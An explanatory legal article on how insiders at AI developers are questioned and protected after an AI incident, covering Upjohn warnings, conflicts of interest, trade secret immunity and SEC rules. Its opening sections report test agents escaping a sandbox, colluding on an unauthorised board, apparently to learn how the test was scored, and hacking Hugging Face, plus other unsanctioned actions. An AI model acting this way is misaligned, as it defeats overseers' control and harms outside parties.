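# Legal representation and protection for insiders who give evidence after AI incidents

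## What investigations follow an AI incident, and whom do they question?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or escapes the control of the people running it. Investigators can reconstruct much of what happened from computer logs, but logs seldom show who at the developer saw the danger coming, whom they told, or why a test went ahead anyway. To learn this, investigators need evidence from insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors and secondees (staff on loan from another organisation) with first-hand knowledge of the work of an AI developer or a public body.

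An insider who talks may lose a job, be sued or, in some cases, be prosecuted. The law determines what an insider may say despite a confidentiality agreement, who pays for a lawyer, and what happens to an employer who punishes a witness. Most of the rules come from ordinary employment, company and criminal law, along with a few recent statutes on AI. The rules differ between the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

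Insiders are especially important in the United States because companies have few duties to report. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad requirement that developers disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm. Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. California also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk of losing control of their systems. If a company sees something alarming in a test, but no data leaks and nobody suffers a loss, it may not have to report it to anyone.

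### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one, broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI. They hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the usual safeguards. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately traded messages on an unauthorised board, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible, according to a letter from fifteen states (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

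An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet, and the company conceded in its own report that early signals could have led it to act sooner (described in Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). Months before the breach, two employees had also emailed top executives to say they worried about how OpenAI was monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could ship on time, and no new security measures followed. This is the employees' account in The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, whose reporters saw the messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

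### Who wanted evidence

OpenAI investigated itself first and published its findings on 26 August. On the same day METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, released an outside assessment. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment for the work. Outside evaluators like these need the company's permission and see only what the company shows them. The three looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not review OpenAI's own investigation or establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, the question on which the staff who raised the alarm could have helped most.

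Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry with a letter dated 9 September, which contained sixteen questions and set a deadline of 1 October. He complained that the three researchers had been unable to query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately and asked, among other things, what restrictions the independent investigators had worked under.

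In the House of Representatives, 29 Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas had already sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August. In the sixth, they asked whether "internal or external actors" had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed nine matters it had left open. By the end of October the two employees' emails were public, and twenty House Democrats pointed out in another letter that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned them (Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). Whoever drafted the reply may not have known of the emails or may have thought them irrelevant, but in either case the lawmakers had received only the company's account.

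None of these House letters had legal force. Members of the minority party cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, according to *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026). A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and a court can punish a person who ignores it. British public inquiries use a "section 21 notice" for the same purpose. Concern about AI has since helped to produce historic majorities in Congress that promise federal legislation on it, according to *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). If the members who wrote the letters in August are in the majority, they will be able to seek subpoenas through the committees.

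In the Iowa-led letter of 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, the chief law officers of their states, told OpenAI to preserve its records, including everything relating to staff who were involved in the incident or knew about it. They also demanded that no employee suffer retaliation for "protected whistleblowing activity" or for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct. Retaliation is dismissal or other harm that an employer imposes because someone reported or testified. British law calls harm short of dismissal "detriment". The demand covers more than most statutes do, because harmful conduct is often lawful, but employees cannot enforce a demand made in a letter.

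The Alabama Attorney General's Office followed up on 20 August with a subpoena to OpenAI (*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). Two of its sixteen requests concern people. OpenAI had to identify every employee, officer and agent who was involved in the intrusion or in the testing that led to it. It also had to identify every one of them who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of *any* model testing, and to produce the documents on those concerns. Identifying a person meant giving their name, address, telephone number and email address. The answers were due on 14 September, along with a list of anything OpenAI had withheld and a sworn statement that it had withheld nothing except on grounds of legal privilege.

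Legal privilege is the rule that confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, made to get or give legal advice, need not be disclosed. The privilege belongs to the client and does not protect the underlying facts. An engineer may refuse to say what she told her own lawyer about the night of the breach, but she cannot use privilege to avoid saying what she saw on her screen.

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena in September and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has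 dealt constructively with Bonta's office (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims. The suit names two OpenAI entities and leaves room for 100 unnamed defendants, or "Does", whom the state may add later (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Californian lawyers routinely include such placeholders, and their use does not mean that the state has any employee in mind. Bonta's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

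On 17 September New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct at AI companies (Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes the complaints confidentially through a secure online portal. Unlike the other inquiries, this one concerns the whole industry. The office can act on tips under the state's data-security law and the federal computer-misuse statute, and from 1 January 2027 under the RAISE Act, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, according to a note for companies on Mondaq. The RAISE Act is the main law the portal is meant to help enforce, but until it applies, the office can act on a tip only if the conduct breaks an older law.

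From the point of view of an individual member of staff, these bodies ask on very different terms.

| Who asks | Must an insider answer? | Under oath? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own inquiry | No legal order, but an employer can discipline staff who refuse | No | Interviews private; OpenAI published a report |
| METR and Redwood Research | Voluntary, with access on OpenAI's terms | No | Report published, with redactions |
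| House Democrats | Voluntary; the letters went to the company | No | Letters published |
| Senator Hawley's subcommittee | Requested by letter; Senate committees can issue subpoenas | Not by letter; usually at a hearing | Hearings usually public |
| Alabama Attorney General | Compelled, though the order binds the company and not its staff individually | Yes, a sworn statement covers the company's answers | Demand published; answers go to the state |
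| California Attorney General | Compelled, once a subpoena or the court's rules reach the person | Yes, in pre-trial questioning and at trial | Filings and trial mostly public |
| New York Attorney General's portal | Voluntary | No, it takes tips and not testimony | Confidential |

### Whistleblower and witness

A whistleblower starts a report, while a witness answers someone else's questions. People often blur the two terms, and one person can easily be both. The two OpenAI employees blew the whistle, at least inside the company, when they emailed the executives. If OpenAI answered Alabama's request in full, the state now has their names, and an investigator may call them as witnesses even if they do nothing more. A witness can also become a whistleblower, for example when a committee calls an engineer to explain how the test environment worked and the engineer mentions a second incident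 that nobody asked about.

The difference matters because the law protects the two for different reasons. Whistleblower statutes protect a report, called a protected disclosure, if it qualifies by its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. The whistleblower chooses all three, though the belief less freely, and a poor choice can leave even a true and worrying report unprotected. The danger may have broken no law, or the report may have gone to a journalist when the statute covers only reports to regulators.

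A subpoena compels a witness to give evidence. A valid order will generally override a private promise of confidentiality, and separate laws forbid punishing people for truthful testimony. Witnesses can't choose the questions and must answer them, subject to privilege and the right not to incriminate themselves. Lying under oath is a crime.

An employee who agrees to talk to an outside evaluator or a congressional aide cannot cite an order compelling them to speak, and the conversation may not count as a protected disclosure either. Much of the questioning after the Hugging Face breach was voluntary in this way. Talking to outsiders can put an employee's job at risk. OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers over their contact with a researcher then at Redwood. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, while the three say they shared nothing confidential.

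### Four kinds of insider and what each can lose

Current employees have the most to lose immediately. Their employer can dismiss them, or retaliate less openly by moving them off a project or cutting their access to the systems they were worried about. AI companies also pay a good part of their salaries in equity that vests over several years, so a dismissal can cost them far more than their monthly wage. Fear of these losses keeps people quiet. When current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter in June 2024 asking for better whistleblower protection, several current employees endorsed it anonymously, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024).

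Former employees do much of the public talking, partly because they can't be dismissed, but their contracts outlast the job. A company can sue them for breach of confidentiality, and those who still hold shares in a private company may need its cooperation to sell them. The 2024 signatories said that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign restrictive agreements not to disparage it. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs* reports that whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

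Contractors usually have the least protection. A client can let a contract lapse without giving a reason, and some employment laws do not cover contractors. They sign confidentiality terms as strict as anyone's, and they may know a great deal because developers outsource much of their testing. For example, Irregular, which evaluates models for OpenAI, identified a separate incident in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access to it.

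Public officials can also have evidence about an AI incident. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents running on an OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during the institute's tests. Such officials hold no equity in the developer, but they can lose their jobs, and disclosing classified information without authority may be a crime.

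Defamation claims and prosecution are further dangers for any of the four. Someone who publicly blames a named manager may be sued for defamation, and even a successful defence costs money, though what a witness says in court is usually immune from such claims. Insiders may also be prosecuted for their own part in events. Merken and Scarcella note that the Justice Department could use existing fraud and computer-crime laws and argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly let its system commit an offence. A prosecutor trying to prove that would start with the people who set up the test, some of whom may have complained about it.

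## Whom does the company's lawyer represent?

The company's lawyer represents the company, not the employee being interviewed. Employees easily miss this after an incident, because the lawyer may be a familiar colleague who wants to understand what happened. The lawyer may also truthfully describe the conversation as confidential, but the company decides how long it stays confidential.

On a Friday close to a release date, a hypothetical engineer at an AI developer approves a test configuration that leaves a route to the internet open, because closing it would delay the run by a week. The AI agents under test find the route and break into another firm's systems. On Monday the legal department emails her to ask her to an interview the next day.

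### The interview

By the time the email arrives, the company has usually told staff to keep their messages, logs and notes. Deleting them after that can amount to obstruction of justice. Outside investigators also want what the company learns from investigating itself. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the fifteen state attorneys general listed any internal review or investigation of the breach among the subjects whose records they were concerned with.

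Two lawyers typically attend the interview, one to ask questions and one to take notes. Whether they work in the legal department or for an outside firm, they are company counsel, meaning that their client is the company. They should begin with an Upjohn warning, a notice that they act only for the company. Then they show the engineer the approval record, the logs and her chat messages, and ask who knew what and when. Afterwards one of them turns the notes into a memorandum, which the engineer will probably never see or correct. The lawyers report to the general counsel or the board, who decide what to tell regulators and the public.

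Not every internal interview involves a lawyer. OpenAI's security team called in the three safety researchers who dispute their dismissals and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An interview with security staff may not be legally privileged unless they are gathering facts for the company's lawyers.

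### The Upjohn case and the warning

The American rule comes from an inquiry into bribery at Upjohn, a drug manufacturer. In 1976 auditors found that one of its foreign subsidiaries had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent managers abroad a questionnaire, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and some 33 other people. The tax authorities then demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court held that privilege covered only communications with the senior managers who would act on the lawyers' advice.

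In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court rejected the "control group" test, which limited a company's attorney-client privilege to communications with the senior managers who act on legal advice. The Court reasoned that junior and middle-ranking staff can also cause serious legal trouble for a company and often hold the facts its lawyers need. Upjohn's employees had spoken to the company's lawyers about their own work, on their superiors' orders, knowing that the company wanted legal advice. The company had kept their answers confidential, so the privilege covered what they told the lawyers.

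As under any legal privilege, the tax authorities could still question Upjohn's people about the facts, and they had already interviewed about 25 of them. The justices also gave special protection to lawyers' notes of interviews, because the notes reveal the lawyers' thinking. They did not decide whether the privilege covers interviews with former employees. Most federal courts have since held that it does for matters from the person's time at the company, but Washington State's highest court held in 2016 that it does not.

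Nothing in the judgment required a warning. Lawyers developed one afterwards, because employees kept claiming that the privilege was theirs too. A task force of the American Bar Association, the main professional body for American lawyers, drafted a model text in the ABA WCCC Working Group's *Upjohn Warnings* (2009). In it, the lawyer tells the employee that:

- the lawyer represents only the company and is gathering facts in order to advise it;
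- the conversation is privileged, but the privilege belongs solely to the company;
- the company alone may waive the privilege and pass the conversation to others, including government agencies, without notifying the employee;
- the employee must keep the conversation itself confidential from everyone except their own lawyer, but may discuss the underlying facts.

The lawyer then asks whether the employee has questions and is willing to go on. The task force wanted lawyers to read the warning aloud from a prepared text before the interview and to document that they had done so. It also suggested adding that the employee may have a separate lawyer, and that the government might prosecute someone for lying to company counsel. In the 2000s, former executives of Computer Associates, a software company, pleaded guilty to obstruction after lying to the company's outside lawyers, who passed their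 story on to investigators.

A company may want to disclose what an employee told its lawyers because prosecutors treat cooperating companies more leniently. Since 2008 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to ask companies to waive privilege, but this helps employees only a little, since a company earns the same credit by disclosing the relevant facts, including who did what. Its lawyers can tell prosecutors that the engineer opened the route without handing over any of the interview memorandum.

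### When the warning is unclear

William Ruehle was the finance chief of Broadcom, a chip company that came under suspicion in 2006 of backdating stock options. Broadcom's board hired the law firm Irell & Manella to investigate. The firm had recently defended Ruehle personally in another case. Two of the firm's lawyers interviewed him on 1 June. A week later, the firm made a court filing for him and the other defendants in a shareholder lawsuit about the same options. It did not advise him to find his own lawyer until late June. In August, on Broadcom's instructions, the firm told the company's auditors what he had said, and in 2007, with Broadcom's permission, the two lawyers told federal investigators. A grand jury indicted him in 2008.

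Both lawyers testified that they had given Ruehle an Upjohn warning, but neither had made a note of it and he remembered none. The trial judge believed him, barred the prosecution from using the interview and referred the firm to the state bar for possible discipline. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. William Ruehle* (2009), the appeal judges accepted that he had reasonably thought the firm was acting for him, and still ruled against him. Privilege covers only what a client says in confidence, and Ruehle had known from the planning meetings that the firm would give its factual findings to the auditors. The judges added that the law firm's breach of state conduct rules would be no reason to exclude the evidence. (The trial judge later threw out the charges because of the prosecutors' own misconduct.)

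Lawyers for America Online, an internet company, told employees that the company owned the privilege, but also that they "could" represent an employee as long as no conflict appeared. Three employees objected when the company agreed to give prosecutors its interview memoranda. According to the ABA WCCC Working Group, a federal appeals court called the warnings "watered down" in 2005 but allowed the disclosure, because offering to represent someone is not the same as representing them. The group's report describes two other cases in which judges criticised lawyers for failing to say whom they represented but still denied the employee a privilege. A bad warning can therefore damage the lawyers' reputations, but it seldom keeps the employee's words from a prosecutor.

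Several federal appeals courts set a stricter standard for an employee who claims a personal privilege over a conversation with company counsel. The leading version, from the 1986 case *Bevill*, requires the employee to show that they approached the lawyer for legal advice, made clear they wanted it for themselves, and got it from a lawyer who knew a conflict might arise. The conversation must also have been confidential and must not have concerned the company's general affairs. An engineer who discussed only the company's own test would fail the last requirement, even if she sincerely believed the lawyer represented her.

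The reasoning in Ruehle is a particular problem for AI staff, because developers often promise a public account soon after an incident. If an engineer knows that the company will publish its findings, as OpenAI did in August, or share them with an outside evaluator, she will struggle to argue that she spoke to its lawyer in confidence.

An insider who claims privilege over her conversations with the company's lawyer might do better in a California state court. State law presumes that communications between client and lawyer are confidential and requires the other side to disprove it, whereas federal law puts the burden on whoever claims the privilege. The presumption helps her only if she can first show that the lawyer was acting for her. The trial judge in Ruehle applied California's presumption, but the Ninth Circuit held that this was an error in a federal prosecution. California's courts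 also apply their own test of which employees' statements the company's privilege covers, and in 2003 one of them declined to follow the Upjohn decision.

### The lawyers' own rules

Each US state adopts conduct rules for its lawyers, mostly from the American Bar Association's Model Rules. California, long an exception, introduced its own Rule 1.13 in November 2018, according to the Daily Journal's *Rule 1.13* (2018).

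The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023) makes the organisation the client. A lawyer must explain this when they know, or reasonably should know, that the organisation's interests are adverse to those of the person they are dealing with. Rule 4.3 forbids a lawyer to pose as neutral with someone who has no lawyer. If that person's interests may conflict with the client's, the only legal advice the lawyer may give them is to get a lawyer. Rule 1.13 also requires company lawyers who learn of a serious violation to report it to more senior people in the company, and if necessary to the board. An engineer who confides in the legal department should therefore expect its lawyers to pass her account on to those people.

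The same confusion can begin before anything goes wrong. In Formal Opinion 514, the bar association's ethics committee considered lawyers who advise an organisation about its future conduct when the people receiving the advice could face liability themselves. The ABA Journal's *Employees, shareholders and others can get confused about an organization counsel's client* reports that these lawyers have a duty to explain that the advice is for the organisation. Suppose the engineer had asked the legal department in the spring whether she could run tests with the safeguards off, and a lawyer had said yes. She might later want to prove this to show good faith. But the privilege over that advice belongs to the company, and if the company refuses to waive it, she may be unable to use her best evidence.

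Under Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict if acting for one client would be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that duties to one would materially limit the lawyer's work for the other. The lawyer may still act for both if the lawyer reasonably concludes that each will get competent and diligent representation, both give informed consent in writing, and neither is suing the other in the same proceeding. One lawyer can represent both the company and the engineer on these terms, but someone other than the engineer must give the company's consent.

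Rule 1.8(f) applies when someone other than the client, usually the employer, pays the lawyer, but it does not determine who has to pay. The client must give informed consent, the payer must not interfere with the lawyer's judgement, and the lawyer must keep the client's information confidential, including from the payer. An independent counsel, whose only client in the matter is the witness, can therefore bill the company without sharing the witness's information with it.

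Rule 4.2, the no-contact rule, limits which outside lawyers may approach an employee. A lawyer may not discuss a case with someone whom another lawyer represents in it, unless that lawyer consents or the law authorises the contact. When the client is a company, the rule covers employees who direct or regularly consult the company's lawyer about the matter, who can bind the company in it, or whose own acts could make the company liable. The engineer belongs to the last group because of the approval she gave. A lawyer for someone suing the company may not interview her without the company lawyer's consent, even if she calls first. Government lawyers have somewhat more freedom to contact employees, especially while they are still investigating.

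Opposing lawyers may contact former employees without the company's consent, because former employees no longer speak for the company. They may not, however, try to find out what those employees told the company's lawyers. This easier access is one more reason former employees so often become the first witnesses. If a current employee hires her own lawyer, opposing lawyers need only that lawyer's consent to speak with her, not the company's.

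### The case for a lawyer the company arranges

Most employees caught up in an incident did nothing wrong and want it over quickly. For them, a company-arranged lawyer has advantages. The lawyer can start the same day, already understands how the tests work, and can get logs and messages that another lawyer might wait weeks to see. Access to documents matters because an engineer who answers questions about a configuration file from memory will probably get something wrong, and a later investigator may take the error for a lie. A lawyer who has seen the other witnesses' records can also sort out honest disagreements about times and approvals before the witnesses commit to conflicting accounts.

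Company counsel may represent the company and the employee jointly, or the company may hire a separate lawyer, known as pool counsel, for a group of employees. The ABA WCCC Working Group advised companies to consider pool counsel even when no conflict of interest is apparent, since a lawyer concerned only with the employees' interests may help the company find out what happened.

Joint representation is the more dangerous arrangement for the employee. Clients who share a lawyer generally can't keep secrets from each other about the shared matter, so anything the employee tells that lawyer may reach the company. If she and the company fall out, the lawyer will normally have to stop acting for at least one of them, and she may lose her lawyer when she most needs one. A federal appeals court in Boston held in 2001 that a company may waive privilege over conversations about company business without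 an executive's consent, even when the lawyer represented both, and that the executive controls the privilege only over what can be separated from that business.

Pool counsel avoids the conflict between employer and employee, but not conflicts among the employees. If one engineer says she warned her manager and the manager denies it, one lawyer cannot argue for both accounts. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.13 Organization as Client* notes that the risk of conflict in criminal cases is so serious that a lawyer should ordinarily refuse to defend more than one co-defendant. A law firm that depends on a large developer for work may also be inclined to favour the company, whatever the rules on fees require, and "coherent facts" can mean the company's preferred version of events. Pool counsel makes sense for employees who saw the alarms go off, but not for the person whose approval opened the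 route.

### Where the engineer's interests diverge

On the Tuesday of the interview, the engineer and her employer want much the same things: to close the route, help the victim and show that nobody meant any harm.

On Thursday the company's lawyers find a message in which the engineer's manager tells the team that the release date will not move, and her reply that the open route should be fine. The company can argue that she bypassed its safety review, and she can argue that management's deadline left no time for one. Because each account helps one side at the other's expense, Rule 1.7 would force company counsel to reconsider if they had been representing both. If they had represented only the company, Rule 1.13 would require them to tell her so. A few weeks later a state subpoena like Alabama's arrives, and the company has to name everyone involved in the test.

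She needed independent counsel before Tuesday, even though the conflict appeared only on Thursday. She knew on Monday that she had approved the configuration, and by the time the messages surfaced, whatever she said in the interview would belong to the company. As a practical test, an employee needs independent counsel if the lawyers are likely to ask about a decision the employee made. Someone who made no such decision can usually attend alone and ask to stop if the questions turn to their own conduct.

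Initial legal advice can be quick and free. *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists three organisations that offer AI insiders free consultations under privilege. An insider's own lawyer can ask the company to delay the interview by a few days, to provide the list of topics and the documents, and to let the lawyer attend. The company may refuse, although it benefits when a witness has checked her facts.

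Refusing the interview outright is riskier. Most companies' policies allow them to discipline or dismiss staff who will not cooperate, and dismissal could cost her any unvested equity. The constitutional right against self-incrimination restrains the government, not a private employer, although a court may take a different view if prosecutors were in effect running the interview. Refusing also means the company will write its report without her account, and it does not prevent a later subpoena. If she faces a real prospect of prosecution, her lawyer may still tell her to refuse and accept losing her job.

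If she instead takes part and her lawyer wants to keep working with the company, the two sides' lawyers can sign a common-interest agreement, also called a joint defence agreement. Normally a client who shows privileged material to an outsider loses the privilege. Under the agreement, people with separate lawyers and a shared legal interest can exchange material without losing the privilege. She might see the company's analysis of the logs, and the company might see her lawyer's summary of her account. Unlike a joint client, she keeps a lawyer loyal only to her and chooses what to share. Neither side may disclose the other's material without consent.

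If prosecutors later offer the insider leniency for her testimony, she will probably have to leave the joint defence agreement. The sharing of information then stops, but she must still keep confidential what she learned through the agreement. She must usually return the company's documents and may not repeat what its lawyers told hers. She can still tell prosecutors everything she did and saw herself. The company must also keep what she shared confidential, but some agreements allow its lawyers to use it when cross-examining her, so the terms are worth checking before anyone signs. In *United States v. Henke* (2000), a Californian fraud case, one of three defendants left the joint defence and testified against the others. Their lawyers said they could not cross-examine him properly without using his confidences, and the Ninth Circuit overturned the convictions because the trial judge had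 refused to let the lawyers withdraw from the case. Most agreements also require notice of withdrawal, so the company will guess why she is leaving, perhaps while she still works there.

### England

In England, too, the company's lawyer acts only for the company, but privilege protects fewer interviews. *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003) limited legal advice privilege to communications with the people a company has authorised to seek and receive the advice, which is close to the test the US Supreme Court rejected in 1981. An interview with an ordinary engineer will usually fall outside it. The company can still claim litigation privilege if it held the interview mainly to prepare for adversarial proceedings it reasonably expected, such as a prosecution. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the Court of Appeal accepted that claim for a mining company's interviews, and criticised the 2003 rule while holding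 itself bound by it. Preparing for a public inquiry does not normally count, because an inquiry is not adversarial. Outsiders may therefore be able to obtain what the engineer said even if the company wants to keep it private. English solicitors often give a version of the Upjohn warning, but it needs different wording because a lawyer who promises that the conversation is privileged may be wrong. Their regulator's rules also bar them from acting for both company and employee where there is a conflict or a significant risk of one, with narrow exceptions that require written consent.

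## What may an insider disclose despite a confidentiality agreement?

Almost everyone who works for an AI developer signs a confidentiality agreement on joining, and some sign a second one on leaving. Courts mostly enforce these contracts. An engineer who explains her employer's training methods to a friend at a rival laboratory cannot defend herself by citing the public interest. But American law does not let a contract block certain disclosures, and whether a disclosure qualifies depends mainly on who receives it.

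| Listener | What protects the insider | Where the protection runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Legal privilege, and immunity from trade secret claims | The immunity requires a suspected violation of law |
| An American regulator or prosecutor | The same immunity; for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also a ban on impeding reports | A danger that breaks no law |
| Congress or a state legislature | The same immunity for confidential briefings; stronger protection for formal testimony | Informal talks with aides; secrets told at a public hearing |
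| A court | The same immunity for sealed filings; a subpoena generally overrides the contract | Anything she files openly |
| A journalist | Almost nothing | Everything the contract covers |

### The trade secret immunity

A trade secret is information that has value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what goes on inside an AI developer could qualify, including test results. The U.S. Congress, in the *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016*, gave companies a right to sue over misused trade secrets in federal court. The same act created an immunity for whistleblowers, now in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It shields a person from civil and criminal liability under any federal or state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in one of two ways:

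- in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law;
- in a document filed in a lawsuit or other proceeding under seal, so that the public cannot read it.

The engineer who left the route to the internet open may describe the test environment to her own lawyer, who may pass the description to the state attorney general, because the immunity also covers indirect disclosure. She needs only to suspect a violation. The immunity doesn't protect her if she gives the same description to a foreign official, such as someone at Britain's AI Security Institute, or reveals a secret at a televised hearing, because that disclosure isn't made "in confidence". A witness who has to discuss technical secrets can ask the committee for a closed session. Someone with a second motive, such as writing a book, could also have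 trouble claiming the immunity because of the word "solely".

Contractors and consultants count as employees here. Employers must mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement with employees, or refer in it to a policy on reporting violations. An employer who does neither can still sue the employee, but cannot recover legal fees or the extra damages, up to twice the loss, that courts may award for malicious misuse.

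The immunity has two practical limits. It covers only trade secret law, so a company can still sue for breach of contract. Judges usually refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime to the authorities, but the insider might have to go to court to establish that. The immunity is also a defence, so a company can sue before a court has decided whether it applies. In 2016, a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to dismiss a suit by Unum, an insurer, against a manager who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer, because the manager had not yet shown that he met the conditions for immunity.

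### A danger that breaks no law

The phrase "violation of law" leaves the biggest gap. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose routine tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model, and publicly misrepresents the test results. They conclude that the company's conduct may not be unlawful, and doubt that an employee who told the government in confidence would have any remedy if the company fired her.

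An employee who sees her company break its own safety framework or lie about a test now seems to have somewhat stronger grounds to suspect a violation of law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and has prohibited them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Misleading investors may also be securities fraud, and misleading customers may break consumer law.

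The remaining gap is reckless conduct that no regulation covers, by a company that hasn't lied or broken a promise. Our engineer's open route was probably in this category before the breach. Once another firm's systems had been compromised, a report about the route would concern a possible computer crime. The immunity is therefore weakest before a breach, when a warning would be most useful. She can still give a warning that contains no trade secret, such as "the test network isn't properly isolated, and you should ask to see the configuration", although her contract may treat even that as confidential.

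A bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports to officials of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, even if the danger breaks no law. It would also make contracts that waive this protection unenforceable. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November.

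### Reports to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The rule makes an exception for agreements about information covered by a lawyer's duties to a client. It also allows SEC staff to speak directly with an employee who contacted them first, without the consent of the company's lawyer.

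Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?* points out that the SEC can enforce the rule without showing that anyone intended to impede a report. The SEC first penalised a company under the rule in 2015. The company, the contractor KBR, had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be dismissed for discussing the interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting. An AI company would run the same risk if its lawyers ended an interview with a similar warning and made no exception for regulators. The SEC has enforced the rule against both private and listed companies. Mondaq reports that one case was against a sports memorabilia auction site whose agreements barred its investors from talking to the SEC.

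Most of the other cases have ended in settlements, so judges have seldom had to consider Rule 21F-17(a). After seven more companies settled, Bishop's *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* questioned whether the SEC had the power to enforce the rule this broadly. For AI staff, the bigger limit is the subject matter the rule covers. It protects a report that the company deceived investors about safety testing, but not a report that the testing was dangerous.

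### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold, the terms would have indefinitely barred those who signed from criticising the company, even on the basis of facts already public.

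Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He estimated the equity at stake at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026) reports that he apparently forfeited it. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. The threat could still work, because departing employees had no way of knowing that OpenAI would not carry it out.

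OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms, and released former staff from non-disparagement promises unless the promise was mutual. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" open letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity". They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements covering risk-related concerns, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. American law gives private-sector employees no general right to make such disclosures.

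The whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements was narrower and legally stronger, because Rule 21F-17 plainly forbids requiring staff to get the company's consent before going to federal authorities. The whistleblowers also objected to terms that made staff give up SEC whistleblower awards.

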